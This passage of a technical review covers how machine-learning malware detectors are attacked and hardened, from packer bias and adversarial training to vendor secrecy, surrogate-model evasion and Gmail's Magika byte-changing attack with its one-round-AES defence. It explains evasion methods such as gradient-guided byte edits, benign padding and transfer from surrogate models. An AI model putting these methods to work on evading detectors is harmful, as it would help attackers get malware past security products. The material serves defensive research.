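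Aghakhani and colleagues deliberately reproduced the mistake by training a random forest on 3,956 unpacked harmless files and 3,956 packed malicious ones. On new files of the same two kinds, it missed 3.82% of the malware and flagged 2.64% of the harmless programs. It flagged 23.40% of packed harmless programs, a problem that a vendor would not have noticed if it tested only on files like those in its training set.

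The remedy is to train on both packed and unpacked harmless files. In a version of the experiment that used files the researchers had packed themselves, a model trained without packed harmless files flagged 99.76% of packed harmless programs. The rate fell to 16.03% when all the harmless training files were packed. However, adding too many packed files can increase false positives on unpacked programs. In a parallel test on files from the wild, the false-positive rate on unpacked harmless programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as packed files replaced unpacked ones in the training set.

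Harmless and malicious training files must also use the same packers. Aghakhani and colleagues packed harmless training files with four packers and malicious ones with the other five, then swapped the groups for the test. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model had learned to identify the packer. A vendor that collects files without balancing the packers will have the same problem, since criminals and software companies favour different ones. At least 13 packers appeared only in the malicious half of the collected data.

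There is evidence that commercial detectors have treated packing itself as a sign of malware. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues sent packed files to six VirusTotal engines whose makers described them as machine-learning detectors that use only static features. They submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer. Across the nine existing packers, the engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files and missed between 9% and 34% of the malware. This evidence is seven years old and comes from outside tests of unnamed engines. The product on a customer's machine can also consult an allowlist and the vendor's servers, which would clear some of these files. Even so, error rates this high on harmless files are hard to explain unless the engines treated packing as suspicious.

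*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), by contrast, found no significant link between off-the-shelf packing and misclassification by models that use static features. It attributed this to the parts of a file that common packers leave readable. That fits one of Aghakhani's results, in which models trained and tested on files from a single packer flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of harmless files and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malware, depending on the packer. The models could separate the two classes using leftovers such as the headers of embedded resources or the declared size of the program's data, though these do not reveal what the program does.

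In a recent reply, *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) tested whether balancing the training set is enough. Using the same collected files, they trained models on six mixtures in which the packed share of the harmless files rose from none to all. They then used TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a model, to see which features mattered. With no packed harmless files, the models relied on compiler traces that packing erases. When packed harmless files were added, the models switched to another shortcut, remnants of digital certificates. In one run, the leading certificate trace appeared in 1,174 of 1,758 packed harmless files and only 180 of 4,396 malicious ones. By their count, at least 85% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

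That count depends on a debatable classification, because whether a program has a certificate is useful evidence. Incer and colleagues deliberately kept a signature feature in their monotonic detector. The data also contain no unpacked malware, so none of the six mixtures resembles what a vendor sees. The narrower finding that matters for hardening is that removing one shortcut from the training data led the models to another, and LockerGoga's attackers had already shown that criminals can obtain a trusted certificate.

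### Random changes and targeted ones

Lucas and colleagues compared data augmentation with adversarial training. Their detector, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, was trained on data from a collection of 278,316 Windows programs. One of their three automatic attacks moves pieces of code to another part of the file, another replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and the third adds bytes that never run. Each attack had full access to the model and up to 200 rounds to alter each of 100 malicious files. An attack succeeded if it lowered the file's score below the threshold that gives a 0.1% false-positive rate.

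Training on randomly altered files helped little. Training on files with randomly moved code reduced the success of the code-moving attack from 90% to 78%, while training on files the attack had altered to evade the model reduced it to 13%. For added bytes, random training cut the attack's success from 84% to 79% and targeted training cut it to 30%. Training on random instruction swaps made no difference. Kaspersky's attempt to train with random noise also failed. For the code-moving and byte-adding attacks, the targeted files took 12% to 20% longer to produce, so random changes saved little time.

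| Altered files in training | Detection of unaltered malware | Evasion by moving code | Evasion by swapping instructions | Evasion by adding bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| From the code-moving attack (average of four models) | 94.8% | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| From all three attacks | 91.2% | 14% | 13% | 21% |

Training against the code-moving attack also helped against swapped instructions, which involve similar edits, but helped much less against added bytes. Training against all three attacks protected the model against all of them, but detection of ordinary malware fell from 96.1% to 91.2%, so the model missed more than twice as many unaltered malicious files. A vendor that trained this way would miss more of the threats its customers meet every day in return for protection against attacks they may seldom face.

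Training against stronger attacks can make a detector worse. When the byte-adding attack could enlarge files by up to 5% during training, the detection rate on unaltered malware fell to 17%. Training with additions of only 1% gave better protection, even against attacks that added 5%. The models gained most of their resistance in the first fifth of training, but stopping then would have been a mistake. At that point, those trained on moved code detected only 89.8% of unaltered malware, and they needed the rest of the training to recover.

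Each targeted file took between 30 seconds and a few hours to make. Lucas and colleagues ran more than 140 parallel processes on thirteen servers, which cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) estimates that adversarial training takes 8 to 12 times as much computation as ordinary training and judges this too much for production, although it is promoting a less demanding defence of its own. The long training times have also prompted research on faster methods, including *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. Vendors have to retrain often to keep up with new malware, so a method that takes ten days per pass is hard to schedule.

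Altering the list of features that the model receives takes less computation than altering the file itself. No file has to run, so the software can easily produce new variants during training. However, some altered lists describe files that nobody could build. *URET* (2023) measured the effect on a model that recognises internet domain names generated by malware. Training on altered feature lists reduced ordinary accuracy from 92% to 82% and raised accuracy under attack from 19% to 29%. Training on real altered domain names left ordinary accuracy at 92% and raised accuracy under attack to 45%. Domain names are much simpler than programs, so these figures may not hold for malware detectors that examine programs, but they are a reason to ask any vendor whether it alters files or feature lists.

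### What vendors say they do

ReversingLabs, which sells file-analysis tools, randomly alters feature lists during training. Its engineers chose to change features from file headers and indicators that appear only in harmless files. Adding harmless indicators to malware teaches the model to ignore them, which is roughly what a monotonic constraint enforces, but without the guarantee. The company tested the hardened model on millions of files with up to ten random changes each, and almost none of its verdicts changed in either direction. The company says that performance on unaltered files did not drop and that it will harden all its models for Windows programs this way from now on.

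The test used the same kind of random changes as the training, which weakens this evidence. Experiments by Lucas and colleagues suggest that an attacker who picks changes by their effect on the detector's score would do much better. ReversingLabs calls its method adversarial training, but by the definitions above it is data augmentation.

CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes an automated pipeline that can produce millions of altered programs, which the company uses to train its models. The pipeline applies a configurable set of attacks from CrowdStrike's own researchers and from open-source projects, and the altered programs still run on a machine with CrowdStrike's product installed. Adding them to the training data brought "an increase of 19% in retention of malware samples at high confidence levels", which appears to mean that the models still detected more malware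 with high confidence after it was altered. In a separate experiment on data meant to resemble real files, the detection rate rose from 80% to 90% at a fixed false-positive rate.

Halving the share of missed malware would be a substantial gain, but CrowdStrike calls the result experimental and does not give the false-positive rate, though it says the improvement held across a wide range of rates. The company says it has deployed the practice, but the figures come from the laboratory. This is still a clearer commitment than it made in 2019, when one of its scientists trained a network on pairs of files, a program and a copy with random text added, and penalised any difference in how the network represented the two. That work used public data, and CrowdStrike said the results had no bearing on its products.

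Palo Alto Networks has published the strongest evidence that a vendor uses such training in a product, though for scripts on web pages. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, the company's research team, Unit 42, used a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript. The team kept the rewrites that most reduced the score from the company's own detector and discarded any that changed the script's behaviour. This fooled the detector in 88% of a few hundred cases. The team then rewrote malicious scripts from 2021 or earlier to make 10,000 new training samples, retrained the detector with them and tested it on real scripts from 2022 onwards. The detection rate rose by 10%. The retrained detector now runs in the company's web-filtering service, where it finds thousands of new phishing and malware pages a week.

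The test on later scripts is good because it used real attacks that the team had not generated, but it does not measure resistance to the rewriting attack. Unit 42 does not report how often that attack succeeds against the retrained detector, or the detector's false-positive rate. The weekly total counts everything the detector finds, so it does not show how much the rewritten scripts contributed.

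*Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025) describes a classifier that looks for malicious content in live requests to online services rather than in files. It defines adversarial learning as continuously training an attacking model and a defending model together, which is closer to the third practice than anything ReversingLabs or CrowdStrike describes. Most of its results concern speed. On an ordinary processor, the large model took 1,240 milliseconds per request, too slow to block requests as they arrive. On an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for AI, with further optimisation, the time fell to 7.67 milliseconds and the system handled more than 130 requests a second.

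Starosta and colleagues report a detection accuracy above 95% on adversarial benchmarks that they do not name. They give no false-positive rate and no result for a model without adversarial learning, so the gain from adversarial learning is unknown. They write that the work "will enable" Microsoft to deploy the classifier, but they do not report in that post that it had been deployed, so their results are not evidence about how Defender judges files.

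Other vendors have published less. Trend Micro recommended in 2018 that developers generate altered malware and retrain on it throughout a model's life, but gave no result for a product. Kaspersky says that its researchers attack their own malware model and that adding the resulting files to training data improves security, but acknowledges that no universal protection exists. *Systems and methods for training malware classifiers* (Sharif, Bhatkar and colleagues, 2021), a patent now held by NortonLifeLock, describes producing training files by repeatedly altering a working program and classifying the result. The patent does not show that the company's products used this method. Mahmood Sharif later worked on the experiments with Lucas.

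Sophos says its research makes its products less susceptible to adversarial attacks but does not name a training method. In 2025 Sophos researchers presented work on improving a classifier of command lines, the typed instructions that start programs, by adding unusual harmless examples. This resembles adding packed harmless files, since it also teaches a model that unusual does not mean malicious. Elastic acquired the security company Endgame, which had earlier studied evasion. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* reports that Anderson and colleagues at Endgame built a tool that altered programs without breaking them, and that the altered programs evaded several products on VirusTotal. That work concerned attacks and does not show how Elastic trains its models today.

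| Vendor | What it alters | How it chooses the changes | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 (Palo Alto Networks) | Web scripts | By their effect on its own detector | Deployed with published results |
| CrowdStrike | Working programs | From a configurable set of attacks | Stated as deployed; figures from an experiment |
| ReversingLabs | Feature lists | At random | Stated as deployed; figures from its own test |
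| Starosta and colleagues (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | Network requests | By training an attacking model | Tested, not reported as deployed |
| Trend Micro | Working programs | By their effect on a model, or at random | Tested, not reported as deployed |

No vendor in the table reports how training on altered files affects false alarms on packed harmless software, an error that Aghakhani and colleagues found in all six commercial engines they tested.

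### Disguises that the training files do not include

Augmentation prepares a model for changes its developers anticipated. Aghakhani and colleagues tested how well a model handles an unfamiliar packer by training on eight packers and testing on the ninth, repeating this for each packer in turn. The model flagged between 5% and 17% of harmless files for six of the packers, and 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. It had learned to rely on version information that most packers leave readable, and the packer with the worst result removes that information.

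Real malware produced the opposite error. A model trained on all nine packers missed about 42% of the packed malware collected from the wild, because many criminals write their own packers or customise existing ones. A vendor can add each new packer to its training data as it appears, but by then attackers will already have used it on the first victims.

Some packers leave a static model nothing useful to learn from. The researchers' own packer encrypted the entire program, and a model trained on thousands of its files reached 72.67% accuracy, almost entirely because harmless programs in the data were larger. When the researchers removed the features for size and randomness and selected the remaining features using a balanced set of files, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. More training files cannot help with such a packer, so a static model has to flag either all of its files or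 none.

Carefully balancing the training data did not protect against padding either. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a model on harmless and malicious files from the same packers. It missed only 5.33% of malware but had a false-positive rate of 9.70%. When they added content typical of harmless files to the 2,494 malicious files it had caught, 2,483 evaded it. Adversarial training against padding would probably have stopped many of these, as it did for Lucas and colleagues. But their attacks worked only on unpacked programs, so it is unclear how well such training would work on packed ones.

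Palo Alto Networks has met a similar limit with web scripts. Its Unit 42 researchers describe an attack in which a web page gets its malicious code from a language model while the page is open, so a static detector has no finished script to examine beforehand. For this attack, they call behavioural analysis inside the browser, as the code runs, the most effective defence, and do not recommend more rewritten training data.

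## Keeping the model and its features out of the attacker's hands

An attacker who can test files against a detector without limit can keep searching for a disguise that was not in the detector's training files. Vendors therefore also try to control this testing, mainly by choosing which parts of the detector to ship to customers.

### On the customer's machine or on the vendor's servers

Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who worked on Defender at Microsoft, described the tradeoff of running a model on the customer's machine in a 2018 talk at the Black Hat conference. The model still works offline, but attackers can install the product themselves and test altered files against it as often as they like without the vendor knowing. They can also take the product apart and study the model directly. Chistyakov and Andreev cite the 2019 attack on Cylance as an example, in which researchers found the model's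 weakness by analysing the endpoint product's code.

A cloud-side model never leaves the vendor's servers, so attackers can test malware against it only through those servers. In its 2019 post, Microsoft argued that this stops attackers from adjusting malware offline until nothing detects it, so they must either launch the campaign untested or test where Microsoft can watch and respond before the campaign begins. An offline computer, however, has only its local models, and attackers can test those in private.

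Moving the model to the servers usually leaves its features exposed. Kaspersky explained in 2021 that legal restrictions and the volume of traffic prevent a product from sending every file to the vendor, so the product computes the features on the customer's machine and sends only those, which are much smaller. Defender's file descriptions and Kaspersky's detector for Android apps both work this way. The attacker is in the grey-box position because the code that computes the features sits on a machine they control, where they can also scan any file to see the verdict. A product would have to send whole files and extract the features on the servers to force the attacker into the black-box position, which Kaspersky considers the hardest to attack from.

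Attackers can also guess features without reading any code. Parikh and colleagues described an attack in which someone sent Microsoft's servers fake traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate. The attackers had correctly guessed that timing, traffic volume and the certificate were three major features of the model. Microsoft noticed because its models could not classify an unusually large share of the traffic, and the attack turned out to target Windows 8. Microsoft then built more models with additional features, which filtered the fake traffic out of the training data. Keeping the features on its servers had not stopped attackers from guessing them, but the attack had to pass through Microsoft's systems, where its staff could see it.

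### Shipping detection records instead of the model

Chistyakov and Andreev describe another arrangement, in which the model stays in Kaspersky's laboratory and customers receive only the detection records it generates. Each record is an entry in the product's database that identifies one group of malicious files. They argue that an attacker who works out how a record operates can get past that record but cannot break the model, which will generate a new record for the altered file.

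Many of these records are similarity hashes. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single byte of the file changes, so a trivial edit defeats it. A similarity hash is meant to give nearly identical files the same value. Kaspersky trains the hash function h on pairs of files that it already knows to be similar or different. If x₁ and x₂ are the feature lists of two files, training adjusts h so that, for as many pairs as possible,

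h(x₁) = h(x₂) when the files are similar, and h(x₁) ≠ h(x₂) when they are not.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that h only rounds a file's size to the nearest 100 kilobytes. Three variants of a malicious program, with sizes of 310, 325 and 342 kilobytes, all get the value 300. One record therefore detects all three, and would also detect a 330-kilobyte variant that the attacker has not yet released. A 360-kilobyte variant gets the value 400 and escapes detection. Kaspersky's hashes combine many features, and the company trains several versions that depend on different ones. One version might depend on the file's structure and another on the text inside it, so a change that evades one may not evade the other.

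Kaspersky's white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes how the product on the customer's machine groups files into buckets by hash value. The product first computes a file's hash from features that are quick to extract. If Kaspersky has found only malware in that bucket, the product blocks the file, and if it has found only harmless files, the scan ends. For a mixed bucket, the product extracts slower features and usually gives them to a set of decision trees trained for that bucket alone. Kaspersky trains these trees on malware from their own bucket but on harmless files from every bucket, which reduces unexpected false alarms. It does not use this method for buckets that contain too many popular harmless programs. It can also withdraw or retrain one bucket's trees without changing the others.

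Those trees are models on customers' machines. The white paper also describes how Kaspersky uses large laboratory models, which can draw on slow features such as sandbox logs, to label unknown files, then trains a smaller model on those labels and ships it to customers. Kaspersky's current technology page, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, lists similarity hashes alongside compact neural networks for behavioural detection that run on users' machines. Chistyakov and Andreev had written earlier that Kaspersky used cloud models or detection records where other vendors might put a model on the device. The later documents support a narrower claim, that the company keeps its largest models in the laboratory.

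The white paper also describes the behavioural network as having only positive weights and monotonic activation functions. This is stronger evidence that Kaspersky's monotonic model reached customers than the 2019 remark about a "concept", and it raises the claim to the second grade, for methods stated as deployed but with no results given. The constraint suits a model shipped to customers because its guarantee still holds after an attacker extracts the model.

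Similarity hashes have no such guarantee. The product calculates them on the customer's machine, so an attacker can check in private whether an altered file still matches a record. Like any signature, a record loses value once an attacker has read it. The attacker cannot see the next record the laboratory will issue, so the protection depends on how soon Kaspersky receives the altered file and responds. Kaspersky says the system's cloud component builds the hashes from several sources, including its automatic malware processing, and makes them available to users of its network, but it does not say how long this takes. Until the new record arrives, customers who encounter the altered file have to rely on the product's other detectors.

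| Arrangement | What an attacker can copy | What an attacker can test in private | Works offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the customer's machine | Features and model | The model itself | Yes |
| Cloud-side model, features computed on the machine | Features | A surrogate that uses the same features | No |
| Cloud-side model, whole file sent | Neither | A surrogate that uses guessed features | No |
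| Model in the laboratory, records on the machine | Features and current records | The current records | Yes, with the records already downloaded |

### Kaspersky's attack on a model like its own

In 2021, Kaspersky measured how much protection a vendor gets from keeping its model out of attackers' hands. Its researchers built a neural network similar to the one in their product and attacked it first with full access, then knowing only its features.

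They trained the network on about 300 million Windows programs, half of them malicious. Lucas and colleagues had roughly a thousandth as many files. The features covered the file's header, its sections, statistics about the bytes in each section, and the text strings in the file. The researchers stored the strings in a Bloom filter, a fixed-length row of zeros and ones in which each string sets a few positions to 1. Adding a string never changes a 1 back to 0. They set the threshold at 1 false positive in 100,000 harmless files, and the model alone then detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

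The white-box attack calculated which change to a file's features would lower the score most, made a small change in that direction and repeated. It could only add new sections, because that rarely affects how a program runs. After each step, it corrected the feature list so that the list still described a possible file.

The attack removed about 89% of the model's detections, cutting the number caught per 1,000 malicious files from about 600 to about 66. Changing only the strings removed 80% of detections, and changing only the section statistics removed 73%, so dropping either group of features from the model would not have solved the problem.

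However, the attack had to fit each file separately. When the researchers averaged the sections that had worked into one general-purpose section, adding it removed only 17% of detections. Sorting the successful sections into groups and averaging each group removed 25% to 30%. In the Cylance attack, by contrast, material from one harmless program worked on several malicious tools. Without such reusable material, an attacker needs either the model or a good imitation of it for every new file.

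The grey-box attack tested whether an attacker who knew the features but lacked the model could evade it by attacking a substitute. The researchers trained surrogate models, with different numbers and sizes of layers from the original, on a large collection of files that the original had never seen. They labelled these files in two ways, once with the verdicts of the full Kaspersky product and once with the original model's own verdicts. They then attacked the surrogates and tested the resulting altered files on the original model. Attacking the surrogates worked about as well as attacking the original, and in some cases better, although it took more steps. Hiding the model therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew the features.

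Kaspersky presumes that other companies' detectors are vulnerable to the same attack, but it had no access to their models. Its researchers changed feature lists and do not mention building or running the corresponding programs. A real string would switch on several positions in the Bloom filter, but they let each step switch on only one because they found that the difference had almost no effect. An attack on working files might do somewhat worse, and the *URET* experiments with domain names showed how much results on feature lists can differ from results on real objects.

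The grey-box researchers could also label as many files as they wanted. An outsider would have to get those labels by scanning files with the vendor's product. Kaspersky does not say how many labels the surrogate models needed, so the study does not establish whether a limit on scanning would have stopped the attack.

Most importantly, the study attacked one static model rather than the whole product. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as a successful attack on one of Kaspersky's antimalware models, but Kaspersky describes the target only as a simple network similar to the one in its product. Kaspersky says that fooling such a model would not by itself get malware past its products, because they also use behavioural detection, cloud statistics, detection rules and human analysts. Its figures partly support this for ordinary malware, since the model alone found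 only about 60% of what the full product detected. But Kaspersky did not report how many of the altered files the rest of the product would have caught.

### The defences that Kaspersky tried

The researchers next tried to protect the network, starting with defensive distillation. Distillation had stopped most direct attacks in Kouzemtchenko's Android experiment, but in Kaspersky's test even the direct attack easily fooled the distilled model.

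Training on random noise did no better. During training, the researchers added a random number of artificial sections to each file, with properties drawn at random around the typical values, and gave every position in the Bloom filter a 5% chance of switching on. They hoped this would make the network robust to extra sections, but it remained vulnerable, much like the models that Lucas and colleagues trained on random changes.

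Only a randomised check gave a positive result. Many neural networks use dropout, which sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random during training. Developers normally switch it off afterwards. The researchers left it on, so the same file got a slightly different score each time, and measured how widely the scores varied. Scores for altered malware varied much more than scores for unaltered malware. The check flagged files whose scores varied beyond a chosen limit, which caught about half of the altered files but wrongly flagged about 10% of the originals.

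Those originals were malicious, so the 10% is not a false-positive rate. Before blocking every flagged file, a vendor would need to know what share of harmless files the check flags, which Kaspersky does not report. If that share were also 10%, a vendor that checks 990,000 harmless files a day would raise 99,000 false alarms, compared with about 10 at Kaspersky's chosen threshold.

The attack in this test also wasn't designed to keep the scores steady. An attacker who knew about the check could aim for scores that are both low and steady. The check might be more useful for choosing which files to send for closer analysis, where a wrong flag wastes processing time but doesn't block a customer's program.

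Kaspersky also discusses monotonic networks as a defence against this attack but did not test one on these files. To use one, Kaspersky would have had to replace some of the network's features, such as byte entropy, because they can fall as content is added.

In Kaspersky's *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI’s machine-learning*, Alexey Antonov, the Kaspersky data scientist whose team attacked the company's model, said he thought such attacks were not yet happening on a large scale because they need highly skilled data scientists and a lot of effort. But he concluded that a product relying on machine learning alone would be a profitable target, because a method that works once can produce many new strains.

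### Watching and limiting the tests

A grey-box attacker still needs verdicts, and when the model runs in the cloud, the vendor supplies them. The vendor can therefore monitor requests for signs of testing, such as one machine submitting a series of unknown files that differ only slightly. It can also limit how many verdicts a customer receives in a given time, or return verdicts without scores so an attacker learns less about whether a change helped.

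Vendors disclose very little about either control. Parikh and colleagues advised developers to set up monitors that warn of possible tampering. Chistyakov and Andreev wrote that repeated testing against a cloud model takes a long time and "would be easily detected." Neither document gives a query limit, a rule for recognising testers or the number of testers caught. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could stay below a published limit, but it leaves the claim of easy detection without evidence.

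Detecting an attacker's queries may be hard. Microsoft's cloud service was handling about 2.3 billion queries a day at the time of the 2018 talk, so an attack that needed 1,000 attempts, NIST's upper figure for recent black-box methods, would make up less than one in two million of a day's queries. Some innocent customers also behave like attackers testing files. For example, a software developer who keeps recompiling a program produces a stream of unknown files that differ only slightly. A rule that looks for near-identical files would also do little against someone collecting verdicts to train a surrogate model, because those files need not resemble one another.

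Vendors have, however, caught attackers testing their products. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025), a security conference presentation, describes one case. While investigating an extortion attempt, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found two machines that did not belong to the client. The attacker had installed older versions of Palo Alto Networks' endpoint product on them to test a tool for disabling such products. Because the machines were connected to the client's systems, the investigators could look inside them. They recovered the tool and videos of it in use, and they identified, with moderate confidence, a person behind its sale on criminal forums. The attempt to bypass the product failed.

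A similar mistake exposed a larger operation in 2026. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that an unfamiliar machine appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts for malicious files. It belonged to an attacker using AI agents to help develop and test malware. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), the lab had one virtual machine running Sophos's product, another running CrowdStrike's and a third with no endpoint product for comparison. Sophos researchers connected the work to known ransomware and data theft.

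In both cases the attacker had linked a test machine to a real customer's systems, and neither vendor attributes the discovery to a query limit or an unusual pattern of cloud lookups. Vendors can only write about the laboratories they find, so the two cases don't show how many they miss.

SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* (2025) describes a market in which criminals buy or rent access to endpoint products, including a service that tests malware against several of them in semi-private conditions. Leaked material from the ransomware group Black Basta indicated that the group tested against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks. Another group, Nitrogen, posed as real companies and bought genuine licences from resellers that checked their customers poorly. Vendors try to refuse illegitimate buyers, as Lawfare notes in its account of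 the report, but resellers can weaken that control.

SentinelOne says it watches for unusual logins to its management console and unusual use of site tokens, the codes that link an installed copy of the product to a customer's account. It revokes access when it finds abuse, which cuts the leaked copy off from the wider platform. Its staff also work with the teams that handle resellers and customers to spot suspicious licence requests. SentinelOne publishes no figures for these measures and withholds some of its methods. Revoking access can deny an attacker further cloud verdicts, but it cannot remove the rules and models already stored on the attacker's disk.

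Those local files have become much easier to study. Chester (2026), in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis*, reports using language models to recover locally stored rules, signatures and models from every major endpoint vendor. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, found that analysis of five commercial products took days instead of the weeks it once took, and calls protection that depends on hidden logic "temporary friction." These findings weaken Antonov's point about skill and effort, at least for whatever a vendor installs on customers' machines.

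Vendors can keep a detector secret for longer on their own servers than on customers' machines. Chester notes that endpoint products constantly send data for remote analysis and that detection on the machine provides only a fraction of their value. An attacker with a perfect copy of the installed software still has to guess how the servers will classify that data, or test against them and risk being seen. Cloud-side models and laboratory-made records therefore make attacks harder and sometimes expose the attacker, but they do not make the hidden model any better at recognising an altered file.

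## A secret input transformation in Gmail's malware scanning

Google could not hide its model in the same way because it had made the model open source in February 2024. The model, Magika, is a neural network that identifies a file's type from its contents, and Gmail uses it to decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used the public copy to attack Gmail's scanning. They then tested several ways to protect the private copy, and Google deployed the one that worked best. Vendors rarely publish figures for both an attack and the defence they deploy against it.

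### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Gmail was scanning more than 300 billion attachments a week by 2020, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). Signatures and file name rules stop some of them, and Gmail also has specialised scanners for particular file types. The scanner for Office documents extracts any macros, undoes their obfuscation and passes the resulting features to a neural network. After Google added this scanner in late 2019, Gmail detected 10% more Office documents with malicious scripts a day.

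Specialised scanners need too much computation to run on every file, so Gmail has to identify each file's type. It can't rely on the file's name because the sender chooses it. Hand-written rules for recognising formats are also fragile, and *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi et al., 2024) shows that a change of spacing can mislead them.

Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and picks the most probable file type. The version in the 2024 paper recognised 113 types with an average F1 score of 99% and took about 6 milliseconds per file. Fratantonio and colleagues estimated that Magika sent the Office scanners several million files a day that older methods would have missed. Google has since extended the public model to more than 200 types, according to *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025).

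Fooling Magika can be enough to get malware through, even though Magika does not check whether files are malicious. If it misidentifies a malicious PDF as another file type, Gmail sends the file to the wrong scanner, and the PDF scanner never examines it. The attacker doesn't have to make the malicious content look harmless, and improving the PDF scanner would not help.

### Thirteen changed bytes

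If Gmail ran the public model, anyone with a copy had white-box access to it. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers could use the open-source model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it, though they thought it might be hard to make such changes automatically without breaking the file.

Nasr and colleagues found that misleading Magika was not very hard. Their attack calculated which bytes most affected Magika's output, changed the most useful one and repeated the calculation. When they ignored whether the file still worked, changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika on 90% of files. They then restricted the attack to bytes that could change without affecting how the file opened, and tested it on seven common formats, including PDF, Word and JavaScript. Changing thirteen bytes was enough in 90% of cases. Thirteen bytes is a tiny part of a file of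 several megabytes, but almost 1% of what Magika receives.

The 90% is the share of files that Magika misidentified, not the share of malware that Gmail delivered. To test the whole service, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to their own account, with the Gmail team's permission, and it arrived. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that signatures would not stop it. They also had to get around Gmail's rules about file names, in a way that would prevent some recipients' computers from opening the file automatically. The test showed that the attack could work against Gmail, but one file is too few to tell how often it would.

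### Five defences that a determined attacker could overcome

The researchers wanted to keep Magika public while Gmail ran a different, private model, so that an attacker would have to prepare files using surrogate models. Nasr and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knew Magika's design and training method, had similar training data and could train many models. They ran all their experiments on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types. Fratantonio and colleagues had excluded from their data any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged, so these tests measure how well a model identifies file types, not how much malware Gmail catches.

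The simplest defence was to retrain Magika from a different random seed, which gives a model with different weights. With 10 bytes changed, files altered to fool one surrogate then fooled the private model 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for an attacker who had the private model itself. But an attacker can train several surrogates and look for changes that fool all of them, which are more likely to fool the private model too. With enough surrogates, this attack was almost as effective as one on the private model itself.

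Changing the private model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, also hindered an attacker with a single surrogate. Again, an attacker who trained surrogates with various architectures regained much of the lost success.

Nasr and colleagues then changed the preprocessing so that the private model took its bytes from secret positions up to a few hundred bytes away from the public ones. This greatly reduced the success of attacks prepared on one surrogate. But the number of plausible positions is limited, and an attack using up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending test files first to narrow down the positions reduced the computation needed.

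Adversarial training instead reduced accuracy on unaltered files. The researchers trained the private model on files in which they had changed a few bytes to fool the public one. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training files had up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% with up to 15. The training also protected only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training files had, and nearly every larger attack succeeded. If the two-point loss applied to real mail, Gmail would misidentify about 6 billion more attachments a week at its 2020 volume. The real number could be very different because the test gave every file type equal weight.

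The fifth defence altered the public model instead. An attack on one model tends to work on another if both respond similarly to the same small change. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) proposed "similarity unpairing", which trains the public model to give accurate answers but respond differently from the private one. The training minimises

L(f′(x), y) + λ · C(x, y, f, f′),

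where f is the private model, f′ is the public one, x is a file and y is its correct type. The first term penalises wrong answers from the public model. C measures how similarly the two models' errors respond to small changes in the file, and λ sets how much that similarity counts. In the 2022 tests, the method raised the average number of queries an attack needed from 46 to 842 and cut its success rate from 100% to 80%.

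Similarity unpairing barely affected Magika's accuracy, and it weakened attacks that used only the public model. But an attacker who knew the method could make many unpaired versions of the public model and attack them together, which sharply reduced the number of bytes needed for 90% success.

### One round of encryption

An attacker could overcome all these defences by training enough models that resembled the private one. The defence that Google deployed adds a secret key, which gives the private model far more possible forms than anyone could imitate. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes over a series of rounds. Gmail's model works as follows:

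1. It takes 1,536 bytes from the file, as the public Magika does.
2. It splits them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes, b₁ to b₉₆.
3. It puts each block through one round of AES with the secret key K, giving cᵢ = R_K(bᵢ). A round substitutes each byte for another, rearranges and mixes the bytes, and combines the result with the key.
4. A neural network trained on bytes transformed with the same key identifies the file's type from c₁ to c₉₆.

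The network can still learn because identical blocks always give identical results. If most files of one type begin with the same 16 bytes, their transformed versions also begin with the same 16 bytes, though these differ from the original ones. Nasr and colleagues also tried a mode of AES in which each block's result depends on the blocks before it, but it reduced accuracy too much.

The researchers used a single round for the same reason. Full AES has at least ten rounds, so changing one bit of a block changes the whole result unpredictably, and the network could not detect that two nearly identical blocks were related. In a standard single round, changing one byte affects only four of the 16 bytes in the result, so some of the similarity survives. Accuracy fell considerably as they added rounds.

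One round of AES would be too weak to protect messages, because anyone with a few blocks and their encrypted versions could work out the key. But Gmail's attackers never see the transformed blocks, and learn at most whether Gmail blocked the file.

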